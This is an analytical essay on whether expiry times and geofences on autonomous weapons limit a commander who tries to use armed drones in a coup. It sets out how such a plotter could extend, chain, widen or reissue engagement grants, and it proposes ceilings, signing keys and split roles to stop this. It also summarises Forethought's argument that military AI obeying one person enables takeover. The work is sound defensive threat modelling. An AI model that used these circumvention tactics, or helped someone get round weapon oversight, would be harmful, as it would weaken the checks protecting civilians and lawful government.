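# Whether expiry and geofence limits constrain the commander who sets and renews them

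## What expiry times and geofences are for, and what the rules say about who sets them

An autonomous weapon system is a weapon that, once a person has activated it, can select and attack targets without further action by an operator. Armed forces want such weapons partly because radio links fail. Jamming, distance and terrain can each cut a drone off from its operators, and a drone that needs a human decision before every shot can then no longer attack. Armed forces can avoid this problem with delegated engagement authority, which is permission, given in advance, for a weapon system to select and attack targets without a further human decision. A grant is one such authorization, with its start time, expiry time, area and permitted targets.

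Suppose a commander launches a drone at 06:00 with authority to attack armoured vehicles in a river valley. At 07:30 jamming cuts the link, and at 08:15 a ceasefire takes effect. The commander wants to recall the drone but can't, so it keeps searching for vehicles under a stale order, which is one still being carried out after the reasons for it or the authority behind it have gone.

Two built-in limits contain the damage, and neither depends on the link. An expiry time is the moment at which a grant ends by itself. The drone needs only a working clock to apply it. If the commander set the expiry time to 10:00 before launch, the drone can keep attacking for at most an hour and three-quarters after the ceasefire. A geofence is a boundary stored in the weapon system, which may not attack or travel outside it. The drone compares its own position with that boundary, so a column of vehicles in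 the next valley is out of bounds however closely it resembles the target.

Suppose there is no ceasefire at 08:15 and the government instead dismisses the commander, who refuses to go and tries to use the unit to stay in power. The drone still serves that commander until 10:00, which might be a tolerable delay. But the commander chose 10:00, and could have entered a date next month, drawn the boundary around the capital, or restored contact at 09:50 and sent another grant.

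A plotter is a commander or official who uses lawful control of forces to seize or keep power unlawfully. Lock-in is how long armed systems keep serving a commander after those entitled to withdraw the commander's authority have done so. Expiry times and geofences could shorten lock-in, depending on who sets and renews them. The existing rules on autonomous weapons cover limits on time and area extensively but include very little about who sets and renews those limits.

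### The American directive

The main US policy on autonomy in weapons is Directive 3000.09. Its first version, the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2012), required weapon systems to complete engagements in a timeframe "consistent with commander and operator intentions". If a system could not do so, it had to terminate the engagement or seek more input from a human operator. The rewritten directive, the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), added a geographic area and "other relevant environmental and operational constraints". It kept the standard, "consistent with commander and operator intentions", word for word.

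The older version also barred semi-autonomous weapons on unmanned platforms from choosing new targets by themselves if communications degraded or failed. Semi-autonomous weapons are meant to engage only targets an operator has picked. The matching paragraph of the 2023 text does not include this ban, although the definition of a semi-autonomous weapon may already imply it. For fully autonomous weapons, the time-and-area clause is the part of the directive most relevant to a drone that nobody can contact.

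Under the clause, the drone in the valley must end the engagement if time runs out while the link is down, because no operator can supply further input. Once the link is back, the operator can supply that input and the engagement may continue. The people who can extend the engagement are therefore the same people whose intentions set its original length.

This wording is weak protection against a plotter because the directive sets no maximum time or area. A drone that hunts for thirty days across a whole province complies with this clause if its commander intended it to. The clause prohibits a weapon from operating for longer than its commander intended or outside the intended area. A commander cannot breach it by setting a longer time or a larger area, because the commander's own intent is the standard.

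The clause applies to "engagements", a term the glossary does not define. A drone that loiters for a day might carry out several short engagements. On a narrow reading, each attack must finish on time, but the searching between attacks has no time limit. A designer who wants the whole grant to end at a set time has to specify that separately.

Other parts of the directive also don't clearly cover deliberate misuse by a commander. The Department of Defense defines an unintended engagement as force against people or objects that commanders or operators did not intend to target, including collateral damage beyond what the law of war, the rules of engagement and the commander's intent allow. A strike that a commander deliberately orders on political opponents is unlawful, but it is hard to call unintended in that sense. The provision on anti-tamper mechanisms is about interference by "unauthorized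 parties", and a commander with valid credentials is an authorized party until somebody cancels the credentials and the weapon receives the cancellation.

The directive subjects commanders to some outside scrutiny. Unless a system is in an exempt category, such as operator-supervised defence of a base against incoming missiles, three senior officials must approve it before formal development and again before fielding. At the development stage, they verify that its design can keep engagements within a timeframe and area consistent with the commander's and operator's intentions. A substantial change in the system's mission, operating environment or targets requires a new review. Combatant commanders, the senior officers who run US operations in a region or a field such as cyber, must not employ or modify a system outside the exempt categories without specific approval. So a drone approved for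 attacking tanks in open country should need a new review before anyone uses it against people in a city.

This review offers some protection against a rogue officer in the field, but less against a plotter near the top, because the reviewers work in the same department and its deputy secretary can waive the review for urgent military need. The review covers a type of weapon and its intended uses. It does not require the three officials to see the expiry time that someone enters on the morning of a mission.

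### The 2026 revision

In June 2026 President Trump ordered a new version of the directive. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) gave the defense secretary 90 days to update it and required a review every year afterwards. *Defining Autonomy*, an analysis from the Washington think tank CSIS, notes that the directive previously had no fixed revision cycle. The deadline fell in early September, according to *The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate* from NOTUS, a Washington news outlet. Anyone designing to the 2023 wording should first check whether it has been replaced, and if so, whether "intentions" is still the standard and whether anyone besides the commander and operator now sets a value.

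The memorandum calls for AI systems that "respect the chain of command and operational authorities". It defines the chain of command as a "properly designated succession of individuals" exercising authority "to accomplish a lawful objective", so a plotter's orders fall outside it. But the memorandum does not name anyone to judge lawfulness when a commander insists that an order is legal, and a drone out of contact could not receive that person's ruling anyway. The White House also wants contracts or other means to ensure that no company can disable or materially modify a military AI system without the government's knowledge and approval. This has an obvious security rationale, but it also makes the manufacturer unlikely to keep limits in place against a government that wants them gone.

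Congress, like the Pentagon, has so far focused on keeping commanders and operators in control of the weapons. Senator Ruben Gallego (2026) wrote to the defense secretary a week after the memorandum to ask about the risks of a rapid update. One of his worries was a revision that "curtails the ability of commanders and operators to exercise human judgement". The draft defense bill that the Senate Armed Services Committee finished on June 10 would write the existing review process into law. It would also require systems to have methods for intervention or termination, a fail-safe route to manual control, and records of target selection data and logic. According to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026), the aim is for commanders and operators to exercise "ultimate human responsibility" over force.

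These provisions would be useful if a machine misbehaves. But a termination command needs a working link, and it does not help if the person who controls it is the one who needs to be stopped. The records could be more useful against a plotter if someone outside the command can access them, but even then they would only provide evidence for a later investigation.

### The draft international text

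Governments have discussed autonomous weapons for years in Geneva through the Group of Governmental Experts on lethal autonomous weapons systems (GGE on LAWS). The group works under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty that restricts arms such as landmines and blinding lasers. Its *Rolling text* (2025), a draft dated 18 December 2025, has a fuller list of limits than the American directive. Under the draft, states should restrict the scale of an operation, including the types of targets, the duration, the geographical scope and the number of engagements that a system can undertake autonomously. They should also confine operation to a defined perimeter and restrict use to military objects.

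The draft's limit on the number of engagements adds a further constraint, because a drone with a twelve-hour grant and a maximum of two attacks can do less harm than one with the same grant that can attack until its munitions run out. The draft also applies the time limit to the operation as a whole, which avoids the American text's uncertainty about time between attacks.

The draft says states should make sure that someone can switch a system off in good time "and/or" that the weapon has a mechanism to destroy, disable or neutralize itself. Because of the "or", a state could rely on a deactivation signal alone, and in the valley example, where contact is lost, that signal never arrives.

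The draft in effect leaves the limits to the people using the weapon. Its restrictions on scale are meant to ensure that "those responsible for their use" can anticipate and control the effects. The next measure, the closest to the problem of renewal, is that the system should not be able to significantly modify mission parameters "without human intervention", including through machine learning in real time. This is aimed at a weapon that rewrites its own mission. If a commander moves the expiry time from 10:00 to midnight, a human has intervened and the measure is satisfied, even if the commander does this every day for a year. The measure does not require a different person to make the change or a second person to be involved.

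These measures have modest legal force. They are worded with "should", although under a following paragraph states must take them into account in design, development and use. The group recorded only a provisional consensus, on the basis that nothing is agreed until everything is agreed, and did not decide what kind of instrument the text might become. The December wording does not show what governments finally accepted, because the group's September 2026 report and the November 2026 treaty conference both came later.

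### What the limits were for

Both texts are meant to prevent accidents and violations of the law of war. The American definition of failure includes human error, malfunctions, degraded communications, software errors, cyberattacks, jamming and decoys. In each of these cases, it is sensible to hold the weapon to what the commander intended. The law of war gives a separate reason for limits on time and place. An attacker has to distinguish civilians from combatants and weigh the expected harm to civilians against the military advantage. That assessment goes out of date as people move, and it is harder to make over a larger area.

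Commanders also remain bound by law and by their superiors' orders. The Department of Defense requires anyone who authorizes, directs or operates these weapons to follow the law of war, applicable treaties, safety rules and rules of engagement. The GGE on LAWS draft places legal obligations on states, parties to conflict and individuals, "not on machines", says nobody can transfer responsibility to a machine, and would have states investigate possible violations. A commander who issued a thirty-day grant over a crowded city could well break the law of war even if the weapon did what the commander intended. Superiors can also set tighter rules of engagement, with their own time and area limits, and an officer who exceeds them disobeys an order.

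These duties have two weaknesses as a constraint on someone plotting a coup. First, the law of war applies to armed conflict, as the Geneva draft itself states, and someone who seizes a capital quickly may never start one. Domestic law still forbids the seizure, but this is a reason not to expect much from weapons rules in particular. The second and more serious weakness is that legal duties take effect through superiors who give counter-orders, courts that convict, and soldiers who refuse. A plotter who expects to control the courts within a week has less reason to fear conviction.

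### Military AI that obeys one person

*AI-Enabled Coups* (2025) is a report by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar for Forethought, a research organisation that studies the consequences of advanced AI. They argue that a coup today needs the cooperation of troops, who in mature democracies mostly stay loyal to democratic institutions and expect others to do the same. Fully autonomous forces could remove the check that soldiers provide by refusing to take part. The report describes several ways this could happen, including hacking and hidden loyalties built in by a developer. The one relevant to expiry times is what they call a "flawed command structure", in which military AI systems obey a single person, who orders a coup.

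In Forethought's illustration, a country in a tense standoff with a rival buys robots to replace soldiers. The head of state, as commander-in-chief, insists that the robots follow presidential orders. The developers train them to follow both the law and the head of state without settling which comes first, so the robots carry out illegal orders in some circumstances. This can happen without anyone planning a coup when the robots are bought, because the head of state has a legitimate claim to command, the right behaviour in a constitutional crisis is hard to specify, and wartime pressure to deploy fast cuts the vetting short. A coup would not require automating the whole army either. Forethought notes that coups have succeeded with a few battalions when the plotters could keep other forces from intervening.

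The paper argues from scenarios, and it says the argument depends on AI far more capable than what existed in April 2025. It also predicts opposing pressure to build systems that follow the law and established rules as well as their leaders. But the part of the argument about expiry times requires much less than a robot army. The paper notes that existing military AI systems simply follow instructions, and that human operators are responsible for legality. A drone that acts on a stored grant without checking whether its commander still holds office already has the kind of obedience a plotter needs, though such drones are too few and can't operate for long enough.

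One advantage of an expiry time over the law-abiding robot that Forethought would like to see is that it ends a grant at 10:00 without anyone having to judge who is in the right. The robot must judge whether an order is legal, possibly in the middle of a constitutional crisis, and a clever plotter may be able to construct a justification that persuades it. But the plotter's easiest way around an expiry time is to issue another grant.

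## How a commander can extend, chain, widen or reissue an authorization

A commander may have other powers over the limits besides issuing another grant. The powers fall into four roles: setting the terms of each grant, loading those terms into the drone by cable on the ground or over a radio link, renewing the authorization with another grant when the last one ends, and waiving rules about any of these steps, such as a rule that no grant may last more than 24 hours.

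One officer can hold all four roles or divide them among subordinates. The Department of Defense directive on autonomous weapons doesn't require different people to authorize, direct and operate them.

Loading belongs on the list, though it is easy to overlook because it looks like clerical work. A drone acts on the values in its memory, even if a superior approved different ones on paper, so whoever controls loading can in effect set the values. The directive also requires senior officials to verify, before fielding, that people can reprogram a weapon fast enough to correct unintended behaviour. That requirement is sensible, but it means every fielded weapon has a channel for changing its software, and the designer has to know who controls that channel.

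### Who holds the roles now

Armies already split some of these roles for other weapons. Army Study Guide's *Scatterable Minefield Request*, an unofficial guide to US Army procedure, describes the steps for mines that a unit scatters over an area instead of burying one by one. The unit first asks for permission to plan the minefield. It may not lay the mines until it also has release authority, which normally comes after it sends a warning 30 minutes beforehand and a higher commander approves. So the officers who choose the place can't act on their choice alone. But the higher commander belongs to the same chain of command, so the split offers no protection if that commander is the plotter.

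Recent American drone policy has moved towards giving the same officer more powers. The Department of Defense's *Unleashing U.S. Military Drone Dominance* (2025) lets commanders at the rank of colonel or equivalent buy small drones, test them, train with them and grant the "authority to operate", a security approval. They may not delegate this authority, and they must keep the drones on closed networks separate from the department's own. These rules do not concern engagement limits, but an officer who buys the drones and clears them for use may well end up controlling what goes into them, and a closed network makes it harder for an outside office to check.

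*Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026) reports on a plan to bring the military's scattered drone efforts under one four-star headquarters, with initial operations by October 2027. The new command would have "service-like authorities". Services such as the Army and Navy mostly equip and train forces, and combatant commands use them in operations. A headquarters that did both could buy a drone, shape its software and decide how long it fights. Congress would have to pass a law to create such a command, but some of these powers could be concentrated without one, because the officials running the project wrote that the defense secretary "can delegate available authorities as necessary".

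Who can waive a limit depends on where the limit is written. The deputy secretary can waive the autonomous weapons directive's senior review but not its clause on time and area. The *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2026, Section 1061* (copied in AGORA, an online archive of AI law) requires the defense secretary to notify the congressional defense committees within 30 days after a waiver is issued. The notice must include the reasons, a description of the weapon and the expected duration. A unit working on 24-hour authorizations could use thirty of them before the notice was due. The law requires only notice, so it gives Congress no power to refuse a waiver.

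Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth has created a "barrier removal SWAT team" to speed up military AI. Air University's *War Department SWAT Team Removes Barriers to Efficient AI Development* reports that the team can waive requirements that do not come from statute. The team belongs to the office of the undersecretary for research and engineering, one of the three officials who must approve an autonomous weapon before formal development. It deals with AI development and might never waive an engagement limit. It could not waive one set by statute, but a designer should assume that people inside the department can waive a 24-hour ceiling that exists only as department policy.

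Outside approval of renewals would also conflict with the June 2026 presidential memorandum on military AI. In *What Trump's National Security AI Memo Gets Right and Leaves Unresolved*, the Council on Foreign Relations notes that the memorandum places accountability for AI use within the military chain of command instead of with external regulators.

### Two hundred drones and a dismissed commander

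In an invented example, a commander with all four roles has 200 armed drones in a river valley. Each drone has a 24-hour grant that began at 06:00 on day one, permits armoured vehicles as targets and sets a circular geofence of 10 km radius. At noon that day the government dismisses the commander, who ignores the dismissal. The drones still accept the commander's credentials, and nobody else has limited the values the commander can set. The drones return to the unit's base to refuel and rearm, so lack of fuel won't stop them.

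If the commander does nothing more, all 200 grants expire at 06:00 on day two, 18 hours after the dismissal. But the commander can extend, chain, widen or reissue them.

To **extend** an authorization, the commander changes the expiry time of the running grants to a later one, 06:00 on day 31. Drones in contact receive the change at once, and the others receive it when they next land. After that, they need nothing more from the commander. If the police arrest the commander on day three, the drones could keep attacking for another four weeks unless someone else recalls, disables or destroys them. Extending is also the easiest move to notice, because anyone who reads a single grant can see that it lasts thirty days.

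**Chaining** means issuing one short grant after another. At 06:00 on day two the commander gives every drone another 24-hour grant, and does the same each morning. By 06:00 on day 31 the drones have had thirty days of authority, just as they would with an extension. No grant has lasted longer than 24 hours, so a 24-hour ceiling on each grant has not limited the total, and an inspector who checks the grants one at a time will find them all in order. The daily renewals may not look suspicious, since a loyal commander in a long campaign would do the same.

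Chaining is also possible under rules unrelated to targeting. Under the White House memorandum, agencies must end contracts with companies that repeatedly act against its policies, with exceptions of at most one year. Agency heads must report each exception to two presidential assistants, but the memorandum doesn't limit the number of consecutive exceptions, so a series of them could last indefinitely.

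A plotter who relies on chaining must stay free and in contact with the drones. If the police arrest the commander on the afternoon of day three, the last grants run out at 06:00 on day four. That is far sooner than four weeks, and it is the main reason to prefer short grants even when nobody limits renewals. The advantage disappears if the commander can prepare a month of grants in advance, each with its own start time, because the chain then continues after an arrest.

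**Widening** enlarges the area or the permitted targets. The commander changes the radius from 10 km to 30 km, which encloses nine times as much ground, or adds trucks and then all vehicles to the target list. The grants still end at 06:00 on day two, but 18 hours may be enough if the new boundary includes the capital. A limit on radius also doesn't stop the commander from moving a 10 km circle slightly closer to the capital with each new grant, so a designer has to limit where the geofence can go as well as its size.

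The Pentagon's senior review gives some protection here, but only if the change falls outside what the officials already approved. If they approved the drone for cities as well as open country, a commander can set a geofence around a city without another review.

**Reissuing** means giving new grants to units that have never had one. Suppose a depot holds another 100 such drones. The commander gives each a 24-hour grant with a 10 km geofence, either to replace losses or to enlarge the force by half. Each grant again complies with every limit on a single grant. Reissuing also avoids some controls that would catch chaining. If each drone counted its own renewals and refused a sixth, the depot drones would start from zero.

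A limit on the number of attacks, like the one in the Geneva draft on autonomous weapons, has the same weakness if it applies to each grant separately. If each grant permits two attacks, the 200 drones can carry out 400 on day one. Chaining allows them up to 400 more every morning, and each drone added from the depot allows another two a day.

A commander can extend, chain, widen or reissue an authorization using powers the unit needs for ordinary operations, without hacking a drone or forging an order. The commander can also combine these moves, chaining authorizations to gain time while widening them to reach new targets.

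### Taking some of the powers away

Forethought proposes a rule that no single individual should control enough military AI systems to stage a coup. Orders would either pass through several officials in the normal hierarchy or need approval from several high-ranking ones, possibly with a judicial veto. Splitting the four roles applies this idea to grants. For example, the commander might still choose the values within limits while someone else controls renewals.

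A powerful leader could undo the separation of the four roles, and Forethought accepts that a leader could remove many of its proposed safeguards. But it expects many would-be plotters to be opportunists, who act only if they find themselves in a position to succeed. A commander who holds all four roles for convenience is already in that position without having planned it. This is a good reason to separate the roles early, when doing so doesn't imply suspicion of anyone.

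There is also a military objection to separation, because waiting for approval takes time. Troops under attack may need their drones for another hour, and an approver in a distant headquarters may be asleep or out of contact. Forethought warns that overly cautious rules greatly reduce productivity and are easier for a power-seeker to remove. One way to reduce delays is to restrict only changes that loosen a limit. A commander should be able to shorten a grant, shrink a geofence or drop a target type alone and immediately, since none of these changes gives a plotter more time or reach.

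The table covers five separations. The simplest is a limit on how long a grant can last, set by someone other than the commander. Another requires a fresh authorization for each renewal, which nobody can produce in advance, and caps the total time or the number of renewals. A third requires a person or body outside the commander's control to consent to a renewal. A fourth protects the drone's settings so that they stay the same as the approved ones, or at least so that an unauthorized change leaves a trace. In the last, someone other than the commander sets the outer boundary and the list of possible targets.

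If the rules define a renewal only as another grant to the same drone, a commander can reissue grants to the depot drones without asking the second approver. The definition should therefore cover every grant to any drone under that commander after the initial deployment. It should also cover setting a later expiry time on a running grant, or the commander could extend grants without formally renewing them.

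Each entry in the table assumes that the commander cannot waive the rule behind the separation. If the commander can waive it, all four moves become available again. "Untouched" marks a move that the commander can still make freely.

| Separation | Extending | Chaining | Widening | Reissuing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ceiling on the duration of each grant | Addresses it | Untouched | Untouched | Untouched |
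| Fresh authorization for each renewal, with a cumulative cap | Partly, if the cap counts total time | Addresses it | Untouched | Partly, if the cap covers all the commander's drones together |
| Second approver for renewals | Partly, if a later expiry time counts as a renewal | Addresses it | Untouched, unless the approver also checks area and targets | Partly, if grants to fresh drones count as renewals |
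| Protected settings between approval and launch | Partly: blocks or reveals changes after approval | Untouched | Partly: blocks or reveals changes after approval | Untouched |
| Outer boundary and target list fixed by someone else | Untouched | Untouched | Addresses it | Untouched |

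## Setting a maximum duration the commander cannot raise

If someone other than the commander limits each grant to 24 hours, the commander still chooses when each grant ends, but only within that limit.

A drone can enforce the maximum duration by itself. When someone loads a grant, the drone subtracts the start time from the expiry time and rejects the grant if the difference is more than 24 hours. It should repeat the check whenever someone edits a running grant, and count from the original start time. If it counted from the time of the edit, a commander could extend the same grant every morning and keep it running for a month.

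Suppose the 200 drones in the river valley have this check. The dismissed commander tries to move their expiry time from 06:00 on day two to 06:00 on day 31, and every drone rejects the change. If the police arrest the commander that evening, before any new grants go out, the drones stop attacking the next morning instead of a month later. The check only works if the commander can't change the 24-hour maximum, so the designer has to decide where that limit is stored and who can raise it.

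### Where to put the ceiling

The manufacturer can build the ceiling into the hardware, for example in a memory chip that can be written only once. To raise it, someone has to replace a part in every drone or buy new drones. A commander with a good workshop might manage that, but probably not for 200 drones overnight and not without many people noticing. The drawback is that a loyal government faces the same slow refit if it finds in the second week of a war that 24 hours is too short.

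A signed software policy is easier to change. A digital signature is a code that only the holder of a secret key can produce, and that a device with the matching public key can check. The drone keeps the ceiling in a settings file and accepts a new file only if its signature is valid. Whoever holds the secret key can raise the ceiling for a whole fleet in minutes. The ceiling therefore constrains the commander only if an office outside the command, rather than the commander's own headquarters, holds the key, because the commander then needs that office to cooperate. Anyone who can replace the software that checks signatures can also remove the ceiling, so that software needs protection too.

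An armed service can instead write the maximum duration into a regulation or a manual. This is easy to do, but the service can raise the limit just as easily, and the department above it can usually overrule the service. A regulation also doesn't change what the drone accepts, so a thirty-day grant that is over the limit will load normally unless a person refuses to load it.

Some weapons already depend on this kind of restraint. Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* (2026) describes weapons that can operate fully autonomously but that armed forces field as semi-autonomous "by doctrine and policy alone". One of its examples is the Altius, a drone from the American company Anduril that can carry out a whole mission by itself. According to a 2023 interview with the company's chief executive, an operator still makes the final decision to attack.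 Just Security attributes this to both the system's design and standard operating procedure, so part of the restraint may be technical, but a commander who writes the procedures could drop the part that depends on them.

With a statute, neither the commander nor the defense secretary can lawfully raise the ceiling. A plotter has to get a new law through the legislature or break the existing one. The Congressional Research Service's *Pentagon-Anthropic Dispute over Autonomous Weapon Systems* lists turning the directive's requirements into law as an option for Congress. Senators Coons and Reed (2026) have proposed something similar. Their *Responsible Artificial Intelligence Defense Act of 2026* would amend the part of federal law on the armed forces to set requirements for reviewing and verifying autonomous weapons. But the directive's present standard is what the commander intends, so putting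 it into law would not create a ceiling unless Congress added a numerical limit on duration.

A statute could also cover forces that a defense department rule doesn't. Human Rights Watch noted in its review of the 2023 directive that the CIA is exempt and that the United States had no government-wide policy on autonomous weapons in law enforcement or border control. A maximum duration set only in the directive wouldn't bind a plotter who ran an intelligence agency or a border force.

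The best arrangement probably combines law and software. A statute can set the maximum duration and name the office that holds the signing key, but it can't stop a drone from accepting a longer grant. Software can do that, but it provides no reason to trust whoever holds the key.

### Scatterable mines

Mines are the best-documented weapons with built-in time limits. Troops spread scatterable mines over the ground from artillery shells, aircraft or dispensers, and a timer in each mine destroys it after a set period. The directive on autonomous weapons excludes mines, so the Army's rules for them are separate.

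The table's settings come from the National Academies' *Current Types of U.S. Landmines*, an appendix to a 2001 study of alternatives to anti-personnel mines. It includes two systems that troops place by hand and one that was already obsolete.

| System | How troops lay it | Time until self-destruction | Who chooses the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| ADAM and RAAMS | Artillery shell | 4 or 48 hours | Factory |
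| Pursuit-denial munition | By hand | 4 hours | Factory |
| Gator | Aircraft | 4 hours, 48 hours or 15 days | Pilot, before release |
| Volcano | Helicopter or ground vehicle | 4 hours, 48 hours or 15 days | Crew, at launch |
| GEMSS (obsolete) | Towed trailer | 5 or 15 days | Operator |
| Hornet | By hand | 30 days | Fixed in the design |
| MOPMS | Portable dispenser | 4 hours, renewable up to three times | Factory; the operator renews |

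The artillery mines come closest to having a maximum duration that a commander can't raise. The Army's Field Manual 20-32, its 1998 handbook on mine warfare, describes their times as "preset during the manufacturing process". An artillery commander can choose between four-hour and 48-hour shells, but can't set a mine to last longer. The people who supply the shells can lower the maximum to four hours by sending only four-hour shells, without having to trust the gun crew to follow a rule. A government could do the same with drones by issuing a unit only models whose hardware limits them to a short duration.

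Gator and Volcano leave much more to the user. The pilot or launch crew can set a minefield to last as little as four hours or as long as 15 days, which is ninety times as long. The hardware prevents any longer setting, but the crew can still choose 15 days where four hours would have been enough.

The Army partly closes this gap with a rule about rank. Field Manual 20-32 sets out who may authorize mines that troops deliver from the ground or by artillery. Senior commanders may delegate authority for long-lived mines, such as those set to last 15 days, no lower than brigade, a unit of a few thousand soldiers. They may delegate authority for short-lived mines, such as four-hour ones, down to a battalion task force, a smaller force built around one battalion. A battalion commander therefore cannot receive authority for a 15-day minefield.

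Drone grants could work the same way. A battalion commander might issue grants of up to 12 hours, and brigade would have to approve anything longer. Units in contact with the enemy would seldom have to wait, and the longest grants would get more scrutiny. Such a table would restrain a plotter in a battalion but do little about one at the top of the same chain of command. It also depends on people following it, since the Volcano crew can select 15 days at launch even if nobody of the right rank has approved it.

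Field Manual 20-32 exempts the Modular Pack Mine System (MOPMS) from the table because the commander has "complete control" over it. MOPMS is a suitcase-shaped dispenser that weighs about 75 kg and holds 17 anti-tank and four anti-personnel mines. According to the Federation of American Scientists, an operator with a hand-held radio can scatter the mines, renew their four-hour timers three times, or blow them all up on command, from up to about a kilometre away. An operator who fires the dispenser by wire can neither renew the timers nor destroy the mines on command. The National Academies list MOPMS as the only scatterable mine whose life anyone can extend.

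The usual figure for its maximum life is 16 hours, the original four plus three renewals of four hours each. An amended version of the manual contradicts that figure, and the timing of the renewals may explain why. The Federation of American Scientists notes that the mines begin to self-destruct after 3 hours 12 minutes, so the operator has to renew them before then. If each renewal restarts the four-hour timer, the longest possible life is three periods of 3 hours 12 minutes plus a final four hours, or 13 hours 36 minutes. The total reaches 16 hours only if each renewal adds four hours to the time remaining. A designer of drone grants should state whether a renewal restarts the timer or adds to the time remaining.

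The exemption makes sense for the Army's purposes. A minefield that stays active after it is needed can block or kill the troops who laid it. A commander with the MOPMS radio can destroy the mines and counterattack through the gap, so there is less need for a senior officer to approve the duration beforehand. This reasoning fails against a plotter, who can use the same radio to keep the minefield active. The manual relaxes its rule for the only scatterable mine whose duration the commander can extend after laying it. It would be a mistake to exempt drones in radio contact on the grounds that their commander can always recall them, because those are the easiest drones for a dismissed commander to keep using.

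Even with the exemption, MOPMS equipment allows only three renewals, whatever the commander's rank. A commander who wants a minefield to last longer needs another dispenser. This limit is a small working example of a cumulative cap, a maximum on the total across successive grants.

The ranks in the manual's table may have changed since 1998. In later doctrine, published in 2011, the Joint Chiefs of Staff call their guidance authoritative but tell commanders to follow it "except when, in the judgment of the commander, exceptional circumstances dictate otherwise". That exception could release an officer from guidance like the table's on who may lay which mines, but it could not extend a timer that the factory had already set.

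Mines are good evidence that an army can accept hard ceilings on duration and plan around them. They are weaker evidence that a ceiling holds against someone determined to get past it, because a short-lived mine often suits the commander who lays it. A mine is also gone once its timer runs out, whereas a drone can land, refuel and receive another grant.

### A ceiling in a treaty

Amended Protocol II, adopted in 1996 under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, limits how long remotely delivered anti-personnel mines, such as those from artillery or aircraft, can remain active. States must design them so that no more than 10% of activated mines fail to self-destruct within 30 days. Each mine must also have a backup feature that deactivates it. With both features, no more than one mine in a thousand may still work after 120 days. The longest Gator setting is 15 days, half the 30-day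 period.

The protocol sets no fixed time limit for anti-tank mines. It requires remotely delivered anti-tank mines, as far as is feasible, to have mechanisms that stop them from working once they no longer serve the military purpose for which troops placed them. This rule has the same weakness as the American directive's reliance on intentions, because the people who use the mines decide their purpose and how long that purpose lasts.

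No commander can waive the 30-day requirement, and the protocol makes no exception for military necessity. When governments joined, they could declare that they needed up to nine years to bring mines they had already produced into compliance. A government can withdraw, but it has to give a year's notice, and if it is in an armed conflict when the year ends, it stays bound until the conflict is over. Withdrawal therefore offers no lawful help to a plotter who needs longer-lived weapons immediately.

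A treaty ceiling binds only the states that join, and this protocol does not apply to riots and similar internal disturbances, so a quick seizure of power might fall outside it. The physical protection comes from the limit that states must build into the mines. An agreement on autonomous weapons could use the same method. The Geneva draft would have states restrict the duration of an operation but lets them choose the maximum. A commander would find it harder to change a maximum that manufacturers had to build in.

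### Waivers for urgent military need

A ceiling set only by department policy will probably have an exception for emergencies. The Department of Defense directive has one for its senior review. In cases of "urgent military need", any of four officials may ask the deputy secretary to waive the review: the undersecretaries for policy, for acquisition and sustainment, and for research and engineering, or the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff. Three of these four carry out each review, so a reviewer can ask for the review to be waived. The directive does not define urgent military need, and it sets no maximum length for a waiver.

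If the deputy secretary waives the review before development, the directive's clause on time and area stays in force, but senior officials do not verify at that point that the design complies with it. The Congressional Research Service (2026) notes that a working group with members from the department's legal, testing and AI offices supports and advises the reviewers, and a waiver leaves that group with no review to advise on.

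Human Rights Watch criticized the department for keeping the waivers when it rewrote the directive in 2023. It and Harvard Law School's International Human Rights Clinic called for limits on the waivers' use and for transparent reviews. Human Rights Watch also questioned whether the review had ever restrained anything. A department spokesperson reportedly stated in 2019 that no weapon had yet required the review, and when campaigners asked again in January 2023, an official declined to comment on individual systems. There was no public record of the review stopping a weapon, so nobody outside the department could tell what a waiver would have let through.

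Congress has since asked for more information. DefenseScoop (2024) reported that the defense bill for fiscal 2025 called for an annual report listing approved lethal autonomous weapons, systems still under review, and any waivers with their dates. A later requirement to notify Congress of each waiver within 30 days is now permanent law. According to PolicyRisk's *Title 10, §130g*, the notice must be unclassified, though it may have a classified annex, and the duty carries over to any directive that replaces 3000.09. But if a new directive dropped the senior review, nobody would need a waiver and the law would not require notice. The defense secretary must separately describe changes to the directive and explain them to Congress.

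The administration argues for flexibility because delay also leads to deaths. The White House blames earlier administrations for "undue bureaucracy" that slowed the adoption of AI, while competitors built autonomous systems with little regard for human oversight. A spokesperson for the national counter-drone task force promised that it "will not accept a slow-moving bureaucracy when faced with a fast-moving threat" (Vincent, 2026, *Hegseth issues new directive to hasten U.S. military's counter-drone pursuits*).

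The directive already exempts operator-supervised systems that defend bases against incoming drones and missiles, where the case for speed is strong because a base under attack can't wait months for three signatures. The case is weaker for weapons that go out and search for targets, which a plotter would also find most useful. Speed also has military risks. Gallego warned that adversaries could manipulate hastily fielded weapons into killing friendly troops or civilians, and that the United States could lose its bases and overflight rights in allied countries as a result.

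An emergency exception is easier to defend for a slow review than for a ceiling, which the holder of a signing key can raise in minutes. The exception to a ceiling can therefore be narrow. The keyholder could sign a file that lets named drones accept grants of up to 72 hours until a stated date, after which the normal ceiling returns automatically. The drones would enforce the 72-hour limit as strictly as the normal one. The keyholder should not be the commander's subordinate, because a plotter will probably also claim an urgent military need.

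### When the mission is longer than the ceiling

For many drones, the designer can set the maximum duration close to the drone's endurance and interrupt almost no missions. A drone that can fly for eight hours has to land by then anyway, and the ground crew can load another grant while it refuels.

A ceiling is a much greater handicap for weapons that stay out of contact for days. With a 24-hour ceiling, an armed uncrewed boat on a 72-hour patrol under radio silence can attack only on the first day and can only watch for the other two. An enemy can also exploit a short ceiling. If it learns that grants last at most four hours, it can jam the link for four hours, and by then every drone still out of contact will have stopped attacking.

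Raising the ceiling to 72 hours for every weapon would solve the boat's problem, but it would also triple the longest time a drone could keep attacking on a single grant. Separate ceilings of 72 hours for the boats and eight for the drones would be safer. The boats would then need closer watching, because they would be the most useful weapons to a plotter.

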